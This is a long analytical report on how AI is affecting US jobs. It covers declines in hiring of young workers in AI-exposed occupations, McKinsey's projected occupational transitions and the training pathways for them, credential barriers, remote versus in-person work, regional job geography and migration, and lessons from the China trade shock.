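Employers have mostly reduced hiring instead of dismissing people. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. Base pay has barely changed in response to AI, although the records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

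### How much of the gap is due to AI

Critics have proposed several other causes. Interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Remote work may make employers less willing to train beginners. The pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are similar in one of these respects but differ in exposure to AI.

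The table shows employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers firms that were in the data from 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Ages 22–25 | Ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | +3.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | +2.5 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | +2.1 |
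| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 0.0 |
| All three | −8.0 | +0.8 |

Interest rates explain almost nothing, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Remote work explains a little, though Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explains much more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young.

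Holding education constant cuts the estimate in half, and the reason is hard to determine. If employers have become less willing to hire recent graduates because the pandemic hurt their education, the smaller number is closer to the effect of AI. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so holding education constant may also remove part of AI's effect. With all three factors held constant, the remaining gap of 8 points is too imprecise to rule out zero.

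Timing is another problem for an explanation based on AI alone, because the decline in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed, these occupations gained about 13 points during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of the decline reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came after late 2022 and took the exposed occupations well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal doesn't explain the whole decline either.

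The firms in the sample may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, small enough that it could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau recently changed how it weights its survey.

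Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe other research with mixed results. Tucker, at the Census Bureau, finds a similar pattern by age and industry in government records. Hyman and colleagues find some signs of higher layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California, which would be worse than reduced hiring. Several other studies, like the payroll study, find no broad decline in exposed jobs.

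The most specific evidence that AI plays a role comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand tasks over or work on them with the model. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over. A typical increase in that kind of use was associated with about 10 points less employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 and almost no difference for those over 40. Where people mainly work with the model, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster. Interest rates would not produce this pattern, which supports McKinsey's distinction between displacement and augmentation.

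In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new edition, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. They describe their results as patterns, not measurements of AI's effect. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but the reduction could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly a fifth.

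### Clerks, programmers and packers

The payroll losses extend beyond computing. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, their estimate for young workers barely changes. Highly exposed occupations include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists as well as software developers. So the data show losses, at least among beginners, in the kind of office work that McKinsey expects to shrink most.

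Experience may also protect clerks less than it protects professionals. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the most exposed lost jobs while the least exposed gained them, and this split extends to workers up to age 30. Exposure makes less difference in occupations where most workers have degrees.

Still, McKinsey projects losses mainly among low-paid workers, many of them well into their careers, whereas the losses so far are among people just starting out in exposed occupations, which pay more than average. Both findings could be right. The payroll study ranks occupations by what language models can do, so it doesn't test how robots will affect packers or dishwashers. It also has relatively few retail workers, because its sample favors large firms and manufacturing. It therefore offers little evidence either way about two of McKinsey's three shrinking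 groups.

How employers reduce staff matters for the 11 million. An occupation that loses 3.5 percent of its workers each year to retirement and resignation, and replaces none of them, is 30 percent smaller after ten years without any layoffs. That is about the size of the office losses calculated above. Fewer experienced clerks would then need to retrain, but more young people would never get a first office job, and McKinsey's count of transitioning workers doesn't include them.

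### How McKinsey grades the routes

McKinsey calls a possible move between two occupations a pathway, and judges it by four conditions: whether employers want more people in the new occupation, how many of the required skills the worker already has, whether pay would fall, and how long any legally required credential takes to earn. Ramírez and colleagues then sort pathways into three grades. The training times in the table come from Neely's (2026) *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, an article based on a newsletter's summary of the study.

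| Grade | What the move involves | Share of transitioning workers | Number, out of 11 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Under six months of training and no pay cut | 14% | 1.5 million |
| Winding | Up to two years of training, or a pay cut | 41% | 4.5 million |
| Unpaved | Large skill gaps, lower pay or further required credentials | 45% | 5.0 million |

Low-paid workers have the greatest need for a pathway into a new occupation but are the least likely to have a direct one. According to Gioino, about 10 percent of those who earn less than $38,000 a year have a direct pathway, compared with almost 40 percent in the top wage bracket. Low-paid workers are also 7.6 times as likely as high-paid workers to need a new occupation. If both figures use similar pay brackets, low-paid workers are roughly 11 times as likely to need a new occupation and have no direct pathway into one.

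Almost every growing occupation pays at least as much as dishwashing, so dishwashers who can't move into one must usually lack the skills or a credential.

A pathway is a calculation about two occupations, and it doesn't show that anyone has moved from one to the other. McKinsey's *Understanding how American workers progress to higher-wage jobs* describes an effort, begun in 2019, to map the paths people had taken from low-paid, declining jobs to better ones. Records of real moves reveal obstacles that a list of skills leaves out, such as employers who won't interview anyone over 50.

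A good match also does not guarantee a vacancy. If a company lays off 20 assistants and has three openings for project managers, at least 17 of the assistants need another route, even if all 20 are suited to the job.

### Three examples

Kutcher and Catlin examine three moves, the first from administrative assistant to project manager. Assistants already plan, schedule, coordinate, document decisions and deal with the people involved. These tasks make up about 58 percent of a project manager's work. Assistants would have to learn formal scheduling methods, forecasting, quality management and business development. The new job pays substantially more, but many advertisements list a bachelor's degree and a professional certification as qualifications, which cost thousands of dollars and take years to earn.

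The second route is from packaging to production fabrication, which means making and assembling parts in a factory. About 52 percent of the skills carry over, including lifting, checking quality and driving a forklift. Fabrication pays better and requires no credential. Packagers would still need to learn mechanical assembly, drilling and how to use particular machines, but employers can teach most of this on the job.

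In the third, a dishwasher becomes a home health aide. Only about 20 percent of the skills carry over, and the dishwasher has to learn to assist patients and check vital signs. Certification takes a month of instruction, though many employers prefer a nursing assistant credential that takes longer. Most healthcare support jobs pay little, so the main benefit of the move is job security rather than higher pay.

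Skill overlap is a poor guide to how hard these moves are. The assistant has the best match but faces the longest delay, and the dishwasher could start work within weeks despite having the worst match. The grades may also be a poor guide, because McKinsey defines them to count only the time needed for credentials that the law requires. No law requires a project manager to have a degree, though employers may want one. McKinsey also writes that barriers can lower a pathway's grade, so the grades may account for employers' preferences in some other way. If they don't, employers will still reject some of the 14 percent with a direct pathway.

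The 58 percent overlap is also based on jobs as they are today. Scheduling and documenting decisions are among the administrative assistant's tasks that software is most likely to take over, and it can take them over from project managers too. By 2035, project managers may spend more of their time on forecasting, quality management and business development, which the assistant has yet to learn, so the overlap could shrink before the assistant finishes a degree.

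The cost of training includes lost wages as well as fees. Someone who earns $36,000 a year and trains full time for six months gives up $18,000 in wages. If the new job pays $4,000 more a year, it takes four and a half years to make up that loss, and the worker still has to pay rent in the meantime. Kutcher and Catlin point out that a parent with little savings can rationally turn down a move that would pay off over ten years.

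### Management as a destination

Management is the third of McKinsey's large growing groups and the most similar to the office work that is disappearing. McKinsey expects AI to help managers more often than it replaces them. Estrada reports that their new duties could include redesigning workflows and making sure staff use AI responsibly.

The payroll data give this some support. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, such as how to resolve conflicts and coach others, and this remains true when Brynjolfsson and colleagues hold education constant. However, the study does not report separate results for managers.

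Few displaced clerks could move straight into management jobs, because companies usually choose managers who already know the work they will supervise. Some of the growth in management, for example, is in running hospitals and clinics, which requires healthcare experience. Even the project manager in Kutcher and Catlin's example is outside the management group, because the BLS classifies project management specialists under business and financial operations.

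Demand for managers also depends on there being people to manage. If software replaces eight clerks in an office of ten, the office has less need for a supervisor, and McKinsey's case for growth depends on other teams expanding. The analysts and junior programmers whom companies are not hiring in 2026 are also the people they would normally promote in the 2030s. That could leave employers with too few candidates for management jobs, or persuade them to start hiring beginners again.

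### Credentials

About 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential (a degree, license or certificate). The law requires one for 38 percent, and employers choose to ask for one in another 47 percent. Kutcher and Catlin conclude that nearly half of the credential problem is a hiring convention. By their figures, the share is more than half, since 47 is 55 percent of 85.

If employers dropped every credential requirement that the law doesn't impose, the share of growing jobs open to people without a credential would rise from 15 to 62 percent. Kutcher and Catlin recommend using practical tests and apprenticeships instead, and argue that these cost less than hiring credentialed outsiders. A company that is laying off assistants in one division while advertising for project coordinators in another could start with its own staff, whose work it already knows.

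But employers have reasons to prefer graduates. A manager with 300 applications can screen them by degree in a minute, and a degree shows that someone has finished a long and sometimes tedious task. A practical test takes staff time to design and mark. Employers can also drop the degree requirement from an advertisement and still choose graduates. With fewer openings for beginners, more graduates will compete for each job, making it easier for employers to keep insisting on a degree.

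Legal requirements are harder to remove, and many of them should stay. A patient can't judge whether a nurse understands drug doses until a mistake happens, and a home buyer can't see the wiring behind the walls. A license sets a minimum standard before anyone gets hurt, and the state can revoke it if a practitioner is dangerous. It can also help people who change careers. A former cashier with a nursing license has the same legal proof of competence as any other new nurse and needs no contacts in the profession.

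Critics of licensing argue that its requirements often exceed what is needed for safety. Most states require hairdressers to complete at least 1,000 hours of training, several times what they require of emergency medical technicians. People already in an occupation often help write its rules, and they benefit from having fewer competitors. Customers pay higher prices, and workers who can't afford the training stay out. These harms grow if millions of people have to change occupations in the same decade.

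Kutcher and Catlin say most legal requirements apply where safety and public trust are at stake, and they want states to remove the rest. Their suggestion to let short qualifications count toward longer ones may matter more for a growing field such as healthcare. A dishwasher who trained for a month as a home health aide could then count that month toward a nursing assistant's certificate, and the certificate toward a nursing license. At present, a worker who starts again at each stage loses wages while repeating the same lessons.

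## How many of the growing jobs must be done in person

McKinsey found that about 76 percent of growing jobs must be done in person. Gioino, who reported the figure, gives work in hospitals, on construction sites and in data centers as examples. Workers have to live within reach of these jobs, which matters for displaced workers in places with little job growth.

Gioino doesn't say what McKinsey counts as remote, and the glossary of the study by Ramírez and colleagues has no entry for it. A nurse who spends four days on a ward and does paperwork at home on the fifth could be counted as remote or in-person. Researchers have used different definitions, and whether 76 percent is high or ordinary depends on which one is used.

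### Judging jobs by their tasks

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely at home. They used O*NET, the database of tasks that McKinsey also draws on, to rule out occupations with duties that need a workplace, such as operating machinery or handling specialized items. They then used BLS data to count the jobs in the remaining occupations. The jobs that could be done at home accounted for 46 percent of all wages, so on average they paid about 45 percent more than the others.

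The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted at the time that Dingel and Neiman's figure of 37 percent was far above other recent estimates. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that the pair saw it as an upper bound, and that just over 5 percent of Americans worked from home before the pandemic.

The method gives each occupation a yes or a no, so it treats everyone in an occupation alike. An accountant who audits warehouses gets the same answer as one who prepares tax returns. The method also depends on someone's judgment of what the tasks require. *Who and how many can work from home?*, a study of Norway, used online workers' assessments of task descriptions and estimated the share who can work from home at 38 percent, with a lower bound of 24 percent and an upper bound of 51 percent.

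Whether a job must be done in person also depends on how well people can do it at home. *Mental health outcomes among United States remote-eligible working adults post COVID-19* counts every job in education as suitable for remote work, and most public schools did move online in the spring of 2020. But only 15 percent of education and library workers did any paid work at home in a typical week of 2025, because schools want teachers in the classroom.

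### Asking workers

Statisticians can instead ask people about their own jobs, which picks up differences within an occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* gives the result for 2024–25. The figure is almost identical to Dingel and Neiman's, probably by coincidence. They counted only jobs that people can do entirely at home, whereas workers can truthfully answer "yes" to a survey if they can do only part of their job there.

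People who say they work at home may do so only part of the time, as an earlier BLS survey for 2017–18 shows. In that survey, 28.8 percent of employees could work at home and 24.8 percent did. About a fifth of those who did were never paid for it. In education and health services the share was 38 percent, and many of these workers were presumably teachers marking homework in the evening. Among office and administrative staff, 18.6 percent did some work at home, but only 9.7 percent had days when they worked only at home.

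Workers' answers also reflect what their employers allow. In 2017–18, 24.3 percent of office staff said they could work at home. In 2025, 25.1 percent did so in a given week. The pandemic had changed employers' rules, and the tasks hadn't changed enough to explain the difference.

The 2025 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People at work by telework status*, which counts the people who worked at home, not everyone who could have. In an average week, 22.4 percent of workers did some paid work at home, and 10.5 percent did all of it there. The share is higher in the American Time Use Survey, which uses a different question and has people account for a single day. HCAMag's *How many workers are still working from home?* reports that 35 percent of people in that survey did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked in 2025. The time-use figure is probably higher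 because it includes unpaid work, such as answering email after dinner.

If BLS used the same rules as in 2017–18, the 36.9 percent also leaves out the self-employed. They are more likely than employees to work at home (36.4 percent did in 2025, compared with 20.9 percent), so including them would probably raise the figure by a point or two.

### Is 76 percent high?

By both main estimates, about 63% of current workers can't work from home. McKinsey puts the share at 76% for growing jobs, 13 percentage points higher.

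That holds only if McKinsey used a similar definition, and it has used a stricter one before. In an earlier analysis of 2,000 tasks in about 800 jobs, it estimated that 22 percent of US employees could work remotely three to five days a week without becoming less productive, according to MarketingProfs. If McKinsey used that standard again, 78 percent of today's jobs would not meet it, and the growing jobs would be slightly more likely than today's to allow remote work.

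| What counts as remote | Share of US jobs or workers today | Growing jobs, at 24% remote, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| The job can be done entirely at home (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% | 13 points lower |
| The employee could work at home (BLS, 2024–25) | 36.9% | 13 points lower |
| The worker did some paid work at home that week (BLS, 2025) | 22.4% | 2 points higher |
| The employee could work remotely three to five days a week (McKinsey's earlier analysis) | 22% | 2 points higher |
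| The worker did all paid work at home that week (BLS, 2025) | 10.5% | 13 to 14 points higher |

McKinsey may also have used a looser test for present jobs. The World Economic Forum (2023), summarizing the same analysis, reports that more than half of the workforce has "little or no opportunity" for remote work. If the 76 percent refers only to jobs with no opportunity, the gap between growing and present jobs could exceed 13 points.

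McKinsey's "growing jobs" may include existing jobs as well as added ones. The added jobs are probably harder to do remotely, because so many are for home health and personal care aides.

Even a true gap of 13 points would have a modest effect on the whole economy. If growing occupations add about 16 million jobs, as McKinsey's totals imply, 13 percent of them is about 2 million, or a little over 1 percent of all jobs in 2035.

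### Which growing jobs are remote

The 2025 data on who worked at home make it possible to compare the groups that McKinsey expects to grow with those it expects to shrink.

| Occupational group | Did some or all paid work at home, 2025 | Did all of it at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Growing** | | |
| Management | 37.9% | 16.5% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| Healthcare support | 10.2% | 7.6% |
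| Construction and extraction | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| **Shrinking** | | |
| Office and administrative support | 25.1% | 14.0% |
| Sales | 23.8% | 11.5% |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| **All occupations** | 22.4% | 10.5% |

In the four growing groups combined, at their present size, 22.3 percent of workers do some paid work at home, almost exactly the national average. The share in the three shrinking groups is 18.2 percent, because so few drivers and warehouse workers can work at home. The 78 percent of workers in the growing groups who do no paid work at home is close to McKinsey's 76 percent, so McKinsey's figure may simply reflect an ordinary mix of jobs.

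The average depends heavily on managers, who make up 78 percent of the home workers in the growing groups. Excluding managers, only 9 percent of people in healthcare and construction did any paid work at home. For a displaced worker who cannot realistically become a manager, the growing jobs are therefore much less remote than the 76 percent figure implies.

Some of the work that the table counts as done at home is in-person work. Three-quarters of the healthcare support workers who worked at home did so for all their hours, even though the job consists largely of washing, lifting and feeding people. Many of them are probably paid to look after a relative or another person who lives with them, so they have to work where the patient is.

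Gioino's examples are also workplaces, where people can have very different jobs. About 15 percent of hospital employees did some paid work at home in 2025. In the construction industry, which employs estimators and payroll staff as well as bricklayers, the share was 10.2 percent, three times the share in construction occupations.

McKinsey's figure is more surprising given how well the growing jobs pay. In 2017–18, 61.5 percent of full-time employees in the top quarter of earnings could work at home, compared with 9.2 percent in the bottom quarter. Ramírez and colleagues place about 60 percent of growing employment in the top two wage quintiles. If those jobs were as remote as other well-paid jobs, the share of growing jobs that can be done at home would be about 7 percentage points above average at the 2017–18 rates. But the well-paid growing jobs are probably less remote than other well-paid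 jobs, because they include nurses and electricians, who must work in person.

### What displaced office workers would lose

About 75% of office and administrative staff did no paid work from home in a typical week of 2025. If employers cut 5 million office jobs, and the people affected worked from home at the same rate as the whole group, about 1.3 million of them would have been working from home at least some of the time.

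The real number is probably higher, because the digital work a clerk can do from home is also the easiest to automate. A receptionist's work greeting visitors is harder to do remotely or to automate. The first office jobs to disappear are therefore likely to include a disproportionate share of the remote ones.

For the others, the chance of working at home depends on which jobs they move to. None of the three moves that Kutcher and Catlin examine would usually reduce it. An administrative assistant who becomes a project manager joins business and financial operations, where 55.9 percent did some paid work at home in 2025. Dishwashers and packagers almost never work at home now, so their moves could hardly lower their chance of doing so. But an assistant who can't afford the training may end up in healthcare support, where the share is 10.2 percent and much of the work done at home is live-in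 care.

Remote work is also less common among workers with less education. Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026) reports that 57 percent of workers with an advanced degree did some work at home in 2025, compared with 30 percent of those with some college or an associate degree.

In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for call-center jobs a choice between positions with different pay and conditions. On average, the applicants would have given up 8 percent of their pay to work from home. Cevat Giray Aksoy and colleagues surveyed employees in 27 countries for *Working from Home Around the World* (2022) and found that they valued working from home two or three days a week at about 5 percent of pay. Women, people with children and people with long commutes valued it more.

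The call-center result is more useful here because the work is clerical. For a clerk who earns $45,000, 8 percent is $3,600 a year. McKinsey's pathway grades don't account for working from home. If the clerk moved to an on-site job at the same salary with little retraining, McKinsey would call the pathway direct, though the clerk might consider it a pay cut. These figures are averages, and some people wouldn't give up any pay to avoid the office.

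### What could change by 2035

The share of employees who could work at home rose by 8 percentage points between 2017–18 and 2024–25. Most of that change probably came from employers' rules and better software, so an estimate of in-person jobs based on today's practices could be out of date by 2035. Remote job postings also rose 33 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the third quarterly increase in a row, according to Scripps News' *Remote jobs are booming again. Here's where the openings are* (2026). Most of those openings favor experienced workers, which doesn't help someone entering a new occupation.

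Telehealth, meaning appointments by video or phone, could make some healthcare jobs remote. It suits psychiatry and follow-up appointments, but CT scans and dressing changes must be done in person. If telehealth doubled the share of practitioners who work at home, the remote share of the four growing groups would rise by about 3 percentage points. Many doctors would also keep making video calls from the clinic, between in-person appointments.

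Care aides' jobs can change even less. McKinsey's 2025 study estimated that about 70 percent of caregiving tasks still need hands-on human abilities, according to NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*. The other 30 percent doesn't become remote work, because aides do those tasks alongside the hands-on ones. For example, an aide talks to the patient and notices changes while helping with a bath.

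Construction companies could use more remotely operated machines, such as cranes and excavators. The operators would probably work in a control room, possibly in another state, rather than at home, so most surveys would still record their jobs as in person. Only some construction workers operate heavy machines, though. If a tenth of all construction workers switched to remote operation, and McKinsey counted them as remote, the remote share for the growing groups would rise by about 2 percentage points. Plumbers and electricians would need robots with much better hands to work remotely.

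AI could also reduce remote work in the growing jobs by taking over the paperwork that healthcare staff can do at home. A nurse who now spends one day a week doing paperwork at home might spend that day on the ward instead.

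## Where the new jobs would be, and whether workers move to them

About 76 percent of the growing jobs in McKinsey's projection must be done in person. A clerk whose office closes can take one of these jobs only by finding a suitable opening within commuting distance or moving, even if the occupation is growing nationally.

### Care jobs are everywhere but data center jobs are not

Healthcare jobs are where patients live. Every part of the country has residents in their eighties, and aides have to be there in person to help them bathe. Data centers, by contrast, cluster because their developers all want plenty of power, fast network connections and cheap land. Northern Virginia has more of them than anywhere else in the world.

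Care jobs also tend to stay in one place longer than construction jobs. An electrician may finish at one data center within months, and the next site can be in another state. Many crews live in motels or trailers during a project, which is hard for anyone with small children or an elderly parent. After the crews leave, only a small permanent staff works at the data center.

Even a very large project may do little to keep people in a state. Meta is building one of its biggest data centers in Louisiana, yet the state had one of the highest shares of outbound moves in 2025, according to an analysis by the moving company Atlas Van Lines in Pro Builder's *States Seeing the Most Inbound and Outbound Movers* (2025). Louisiana has been losing residents to other states for years.

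As a rough calculation, suppose a metropolitan area of 300,000 people gets its proportional share of the national changes. About 9,700 of its workers would have to change occupation in McKinsey's base case. Under the BLS projection for healthcare and social assistance, the area would gain about 1,900 jobs by 2035, enough for only a fifth of those workers. But its healthcare occupations would also have roughly 1,700 openings a year, mostly because people retire or leave. Over a decade, those openings would be more than enough for all 9,700 workers without anyone moving house, although new graduates and immigrants will apply for these jobs too.

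Rural areas get less than their proportional share of health care jobs. Gotkine (2026), in *Nonmetropolitan Areas Have Fewer Health Care Workers*, reports a shortfall in occupations that deal directly with patients. Hospitals need enough patients to keep a surgeon or a scanner busy, so specialized care is concentrated in cities, even though rural populations tend to be older.

The gap could widen. In a study described in *Rural communities bear the brunt of healthcare workforce shortage* (Hughes, 2026), AMN Healthcare expects the country to be short of 86,000 physicians by 2036 and warns that healthcare cuts could bring more rural hospitals close to closure. AMN supplies temporary medical staff, so it benefits from attention to shortages, but the danger to small hospitals is real. If one closes, its patients still need care, and the jobs move to a city that may be an hour's drive away.

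### McKinsey's 2019 projection for cities and counties

In 2019 the McKinsey Global Institute projected job growth through 2030 for individual counties and cities. It expected 25 large cities and their suburbs to gain more than 60 percent of net new jobs, though 44 percent of Americans lived there, according to MPR News. It projected that large parts of the rest of the country would add jobs slowly or lose them.

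McKinsey also expected some smaller places to do well, including Provo in Utah, Des Moines in Iowa, college towns, and rural counties with tourism or mining. Retirement communities such as The Villages in Florida would attract care jobs.

The pandemic disrupted part of this projected geography within a year. Millions of office workers could now live far from their employers, and large cities that McKinsey had put in the same category diverged. The Austin area kept growing quickly, while the Chicago area lost residents in the first years of the pandemic. The prediction about care jobs has held up better, because healthcare has produced most of the recent growth in US employment.

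In 2019, McKinsey expected new jobs in transportation, customer service and sales to make up for those lost to automation. It now expects some of the largest job losses to be in transportation and retail. Many warehouses stand on cheap land outside the big cities, so places that gained from online shopping in the 2010s could lose jobs by 2035.

### Rural workers, and differences by race

The November 2026 study of Black, Latino and rural workers by the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility also compares what people do at work. EconoTimes reports that physical tasks take up 34 percent of rural workers' hours, compared with 28 percent for urban workers, and that rural workers hold 28 percent of the jobs as mail carriers and dishwashers. About one in five Americans lives in a rural area by the Census Bureau's definition, so rural workers seem to have more than their share of these jobs.

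The slower spread of robots gives many rural workers more time. But a rural dishwasher who loses a job has fewer employers within driving distance, and the nearest training college may be in another county.

If all other workers face the same risk as White workers, the 20 percent higher risk for Black and Latino workers means that roughly 8 in every 100 of them would have to change occupation in the base case, compared with 6 to 7 in every 100 White workers.

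Gioino reports that physical work accounts for 35 percent of Black workers' hours, 39 percent of Latino workers' and 26 percent of White workers'. This difference can't explain much of the gap by itself, because McKinsey finds that employers would cut physical and cognitive hours at similar rates. Routine work matters more, and Black workers are overrepresented in all six occupations where McKinsey expects demand to fall most.

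Workers also have unequal access to the new wealth. White workers are 30 to 50 percent more likely than Black and Latino workers to have jobs in the fields where McKinsey expects AI investment to concentrate, such as AI software, semiconductors, robotics and biotechnology. Many employers in these fields are in a few expensive metropolitan areas, so new entrants may need both a degree and the money to move.

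The McKinsey institute's study *The untapped economic potential of rural healthcare* (November 2026) identifies 38 million Americans as "bridge workers" who could move into better-paid careers in nursing and allied health, which includes jobs such as taking X-rays. That is nearly a quarter of all US employees, so the figure must estimate how many people could retrain, not how many would be hired. At 1.9 million openings a year, healthcare employers would need 20 years to hire them all, even if they hired nobody else.

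The study's title puts the opportunity at $340 billion in earnings, or about $9,000 for each of 38 million people. That would be a good raise if the figure is annual but very little if it covers whole careers. McKinsey also writes that even a small share of these workers could together earn billions more over their lifetimes, which is a more realistic goal.

### Americans move less than they used to

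About 20 percent of Americans changed homes each year in the 1960s. The share was about 14 percent a decade ago and 11 percent in 2024, the lowest since records began in 1948, according to Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025). Another set of Census Bureau data shows a similar decline, from 15.4 percent in 2010 to 11.8 percent in 2024, according to GlobeSt.com's *Household mobility reaches record low in 2024* (2025).

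Most of these moves are local. CRE Daily's *Mobility Decline Reaches Historic Low In 2024* reports that only 19.3 percent of people who moved in 2024 changed states, down from 20.1 percent the year before. That works out to about 2 percent of the population, or roughly 7 million people, including children. According to McKinsey's 2019 study, the share of Americans moving to another state halved between 1990 and 2017.

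McKinsey projects that 770,000 workers would change occupational group each year. If one in ten of them also had to change state, they and their families would add only 2 or 3 percent to the seven million people who still do so annually. But young people and college graduates move most readily, while the workers in McKinsey's projection are mostly low-paid and many are well into their careers.

Housing costs are one reason for the decline. Wages are higher in cities such as Boston and San Francisco, but the extra rent can exceed the extra pay for a cashier or an aide. The move may still be worthwhile for a software engineer.

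Homeowners who move may also face the cost of giving up a low mortgage rate. Someone who owes $300,000 on a 30-year mortgage at 3 percent pays about $1,265 a month, and would pay about $1,900 at 6.5 percent. The MortgagePoint's *Household Mobility Falls to Record Low as 'Lock-In' Effect Persists* cites Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies, which attributes the latest decline in mobility mainly to homeowners who stayed put because of high interest rates and prices. The number of renters who moved was stable. Since low-paid workers are more likely to rent, cheaper mortgages would help them less than they would help better-paid workers.

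Licensing makes some moves between states harder. A hairdresser or teacher may have to meet new requirements and lose income while waiting for approval. Licensing can't account for much of the national decline in moves, because most workers don't need a license and moves within states have fallen too. It is a smaller obstacle for nurses, since most states accept one another's nursing licenses under a shared agreement.

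To move, a couple who both work have to find two new jobs. If each partner has a one-in-four chance of finding comparable work in a particular city, and the chances are independent, the chance that both will is one in sixteen. But most of the increase in two-earner couples came before 1990, so it can't be the main reason that moves between states kept falling afterward.

Part of the decline in how often Americans move may be harmless. The population has aged, and older people move less. Jobs have also become more similar across regions, so a nurse or an accountant has less to gain by leaving.

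Evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. The newest official figures on moves between states cover 2024, and the Census Bureau announced them in *2024 State-to-State Migration Flows Statistics Now Available* (2026). The bureau does have newer estimates of immigration, which matter here because immigrants have supplied many of the workers in places that Americans were not moving to. Net immigration fell from 2.7 million in 2024 to 1.3 million in 2025, and the bureau projects 321,000 for 2026, according to RealPage's *Historic Decline in Net International Migration Slows U.S. Population Growth*. (The CBO estimate for 2025 is much lower.)

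Marc Perry, a senior demographer at the Census Bureau, points out in *Decreases in Net International Migration Slowed Population Growth Across the Country* (2026) that states that lose residents to other states depend on immigration to grow. With immigration down, a hospital in such a state will have to find more of its new staff among people who already live there.

### What happened when factory jobs disappeared

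China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to the United States rose quickly. American manufacturers of textiles, furniture and other goods lost business. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes two decades of upheaval in the communities that depended on those manufacturers. Most economists had expected workers who lost their jobs to move to places with more jobs, which would spread the harm thinly across the country.

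Workers mostly stayed put. In a 2021 paper, the same three economists found that the worst-hit areas still had lower employment and incomes in 2019, although the surge in imports had leveled off around 2010. Marianne Bertrand, an economist who reviewed the paper, wrote that the expected out-migration "broadly failed to occur" (Bertrand 2021). The country as a whole gained slightly from the trade, partly through cheaper goods, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*.

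*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses government employment records from 2000 to 2019 to follow individual workers, which the 2021 paper couldn't do. It divides the country into commuting zones, groups of counties in which most people both live and work. A zone is more exposed to Chinese competition if its factories made the kinds of goods that China began to export. To separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand, the paper predicts Chinese exports to the United States from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

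The table shows how a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average fared relative to an average zone. That difference in exposure is large but not extreme.

| Difference from an average zone | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | 0.8 fewer | 1.4 fewer |
| Other jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | 0.5 more | 3.5 more |
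| All jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | 0.3 fewer | 2.1 more |
| Share of current working-age residents with a job | 1.4 points lower | 1.0 point lower |

By 2019, the exposed zones had gained more jobs than other places, but a smaller share of their residents were employed because the working-age population had grown faster than the number of jobs. The estimate of the 2019 gap in employment rates is too imprecise to rule out zero.

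The new jobs went mainly to new workers, both young people who had been under 18 in 2000 and adults, largely immigrants, who took their first recorded US job in the area. Former factory workers filled less than 6 percent of the additional jobs outside manufacturing. More than half of the additional jobs were in health and education, and most of the rest were in retail, restaurants and hotels. About three-fifths of the additional jobs paid wages in the bottom third of the national distribution.

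People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 adjusted to some extent, usually by finding other work locally. For every 100 of these workers still of working age in 2019, about 2.5 more from the more exposed zones had found local work outside manufacturing than from an average zone, and about 1.6 fewer had a job in another zone. Their overall employment rate had nearly caught up by then, but those who had started in low-paid or middle-paid jobs were less likely to have reached high-paid ones.

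Autor and colleagues aren't certain why exposed workers became less likely to leave. Family ties and a lack of savings may have held them back. Falling rents and government benefits may have made staying cheaper. The places they would have moved to may also have had similar factories and been losing jobs.

Research on Sweden suggests that the pattern extends beyond trade and the United States. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) reports that losing a job caused few workers to move to another area, even from places with very poor prospects. Changing industry was much more common. In the industries where job loss did the most damage to earnings, it caused about a third of workers to switch.

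Places that lost a major industry eventually added more jobs than they had lost, especially in healthcare, where McKinsey expects growth now. But this took more than a decade, and employers mostly hired people other than the workers hurt by the losses. If AI has the same effect, McKinsey could be right about the number of jobs in 2035 while today's clerks and packers gain little from them.

Almost every town has offices, so clerical jobs lost to AI would be less concentrated than factory jobs lost to Chinese imports, and fewer towns would lose most of their employers at once. But moving would also help less, because a clerk would find offices cutting staff in the next city too.

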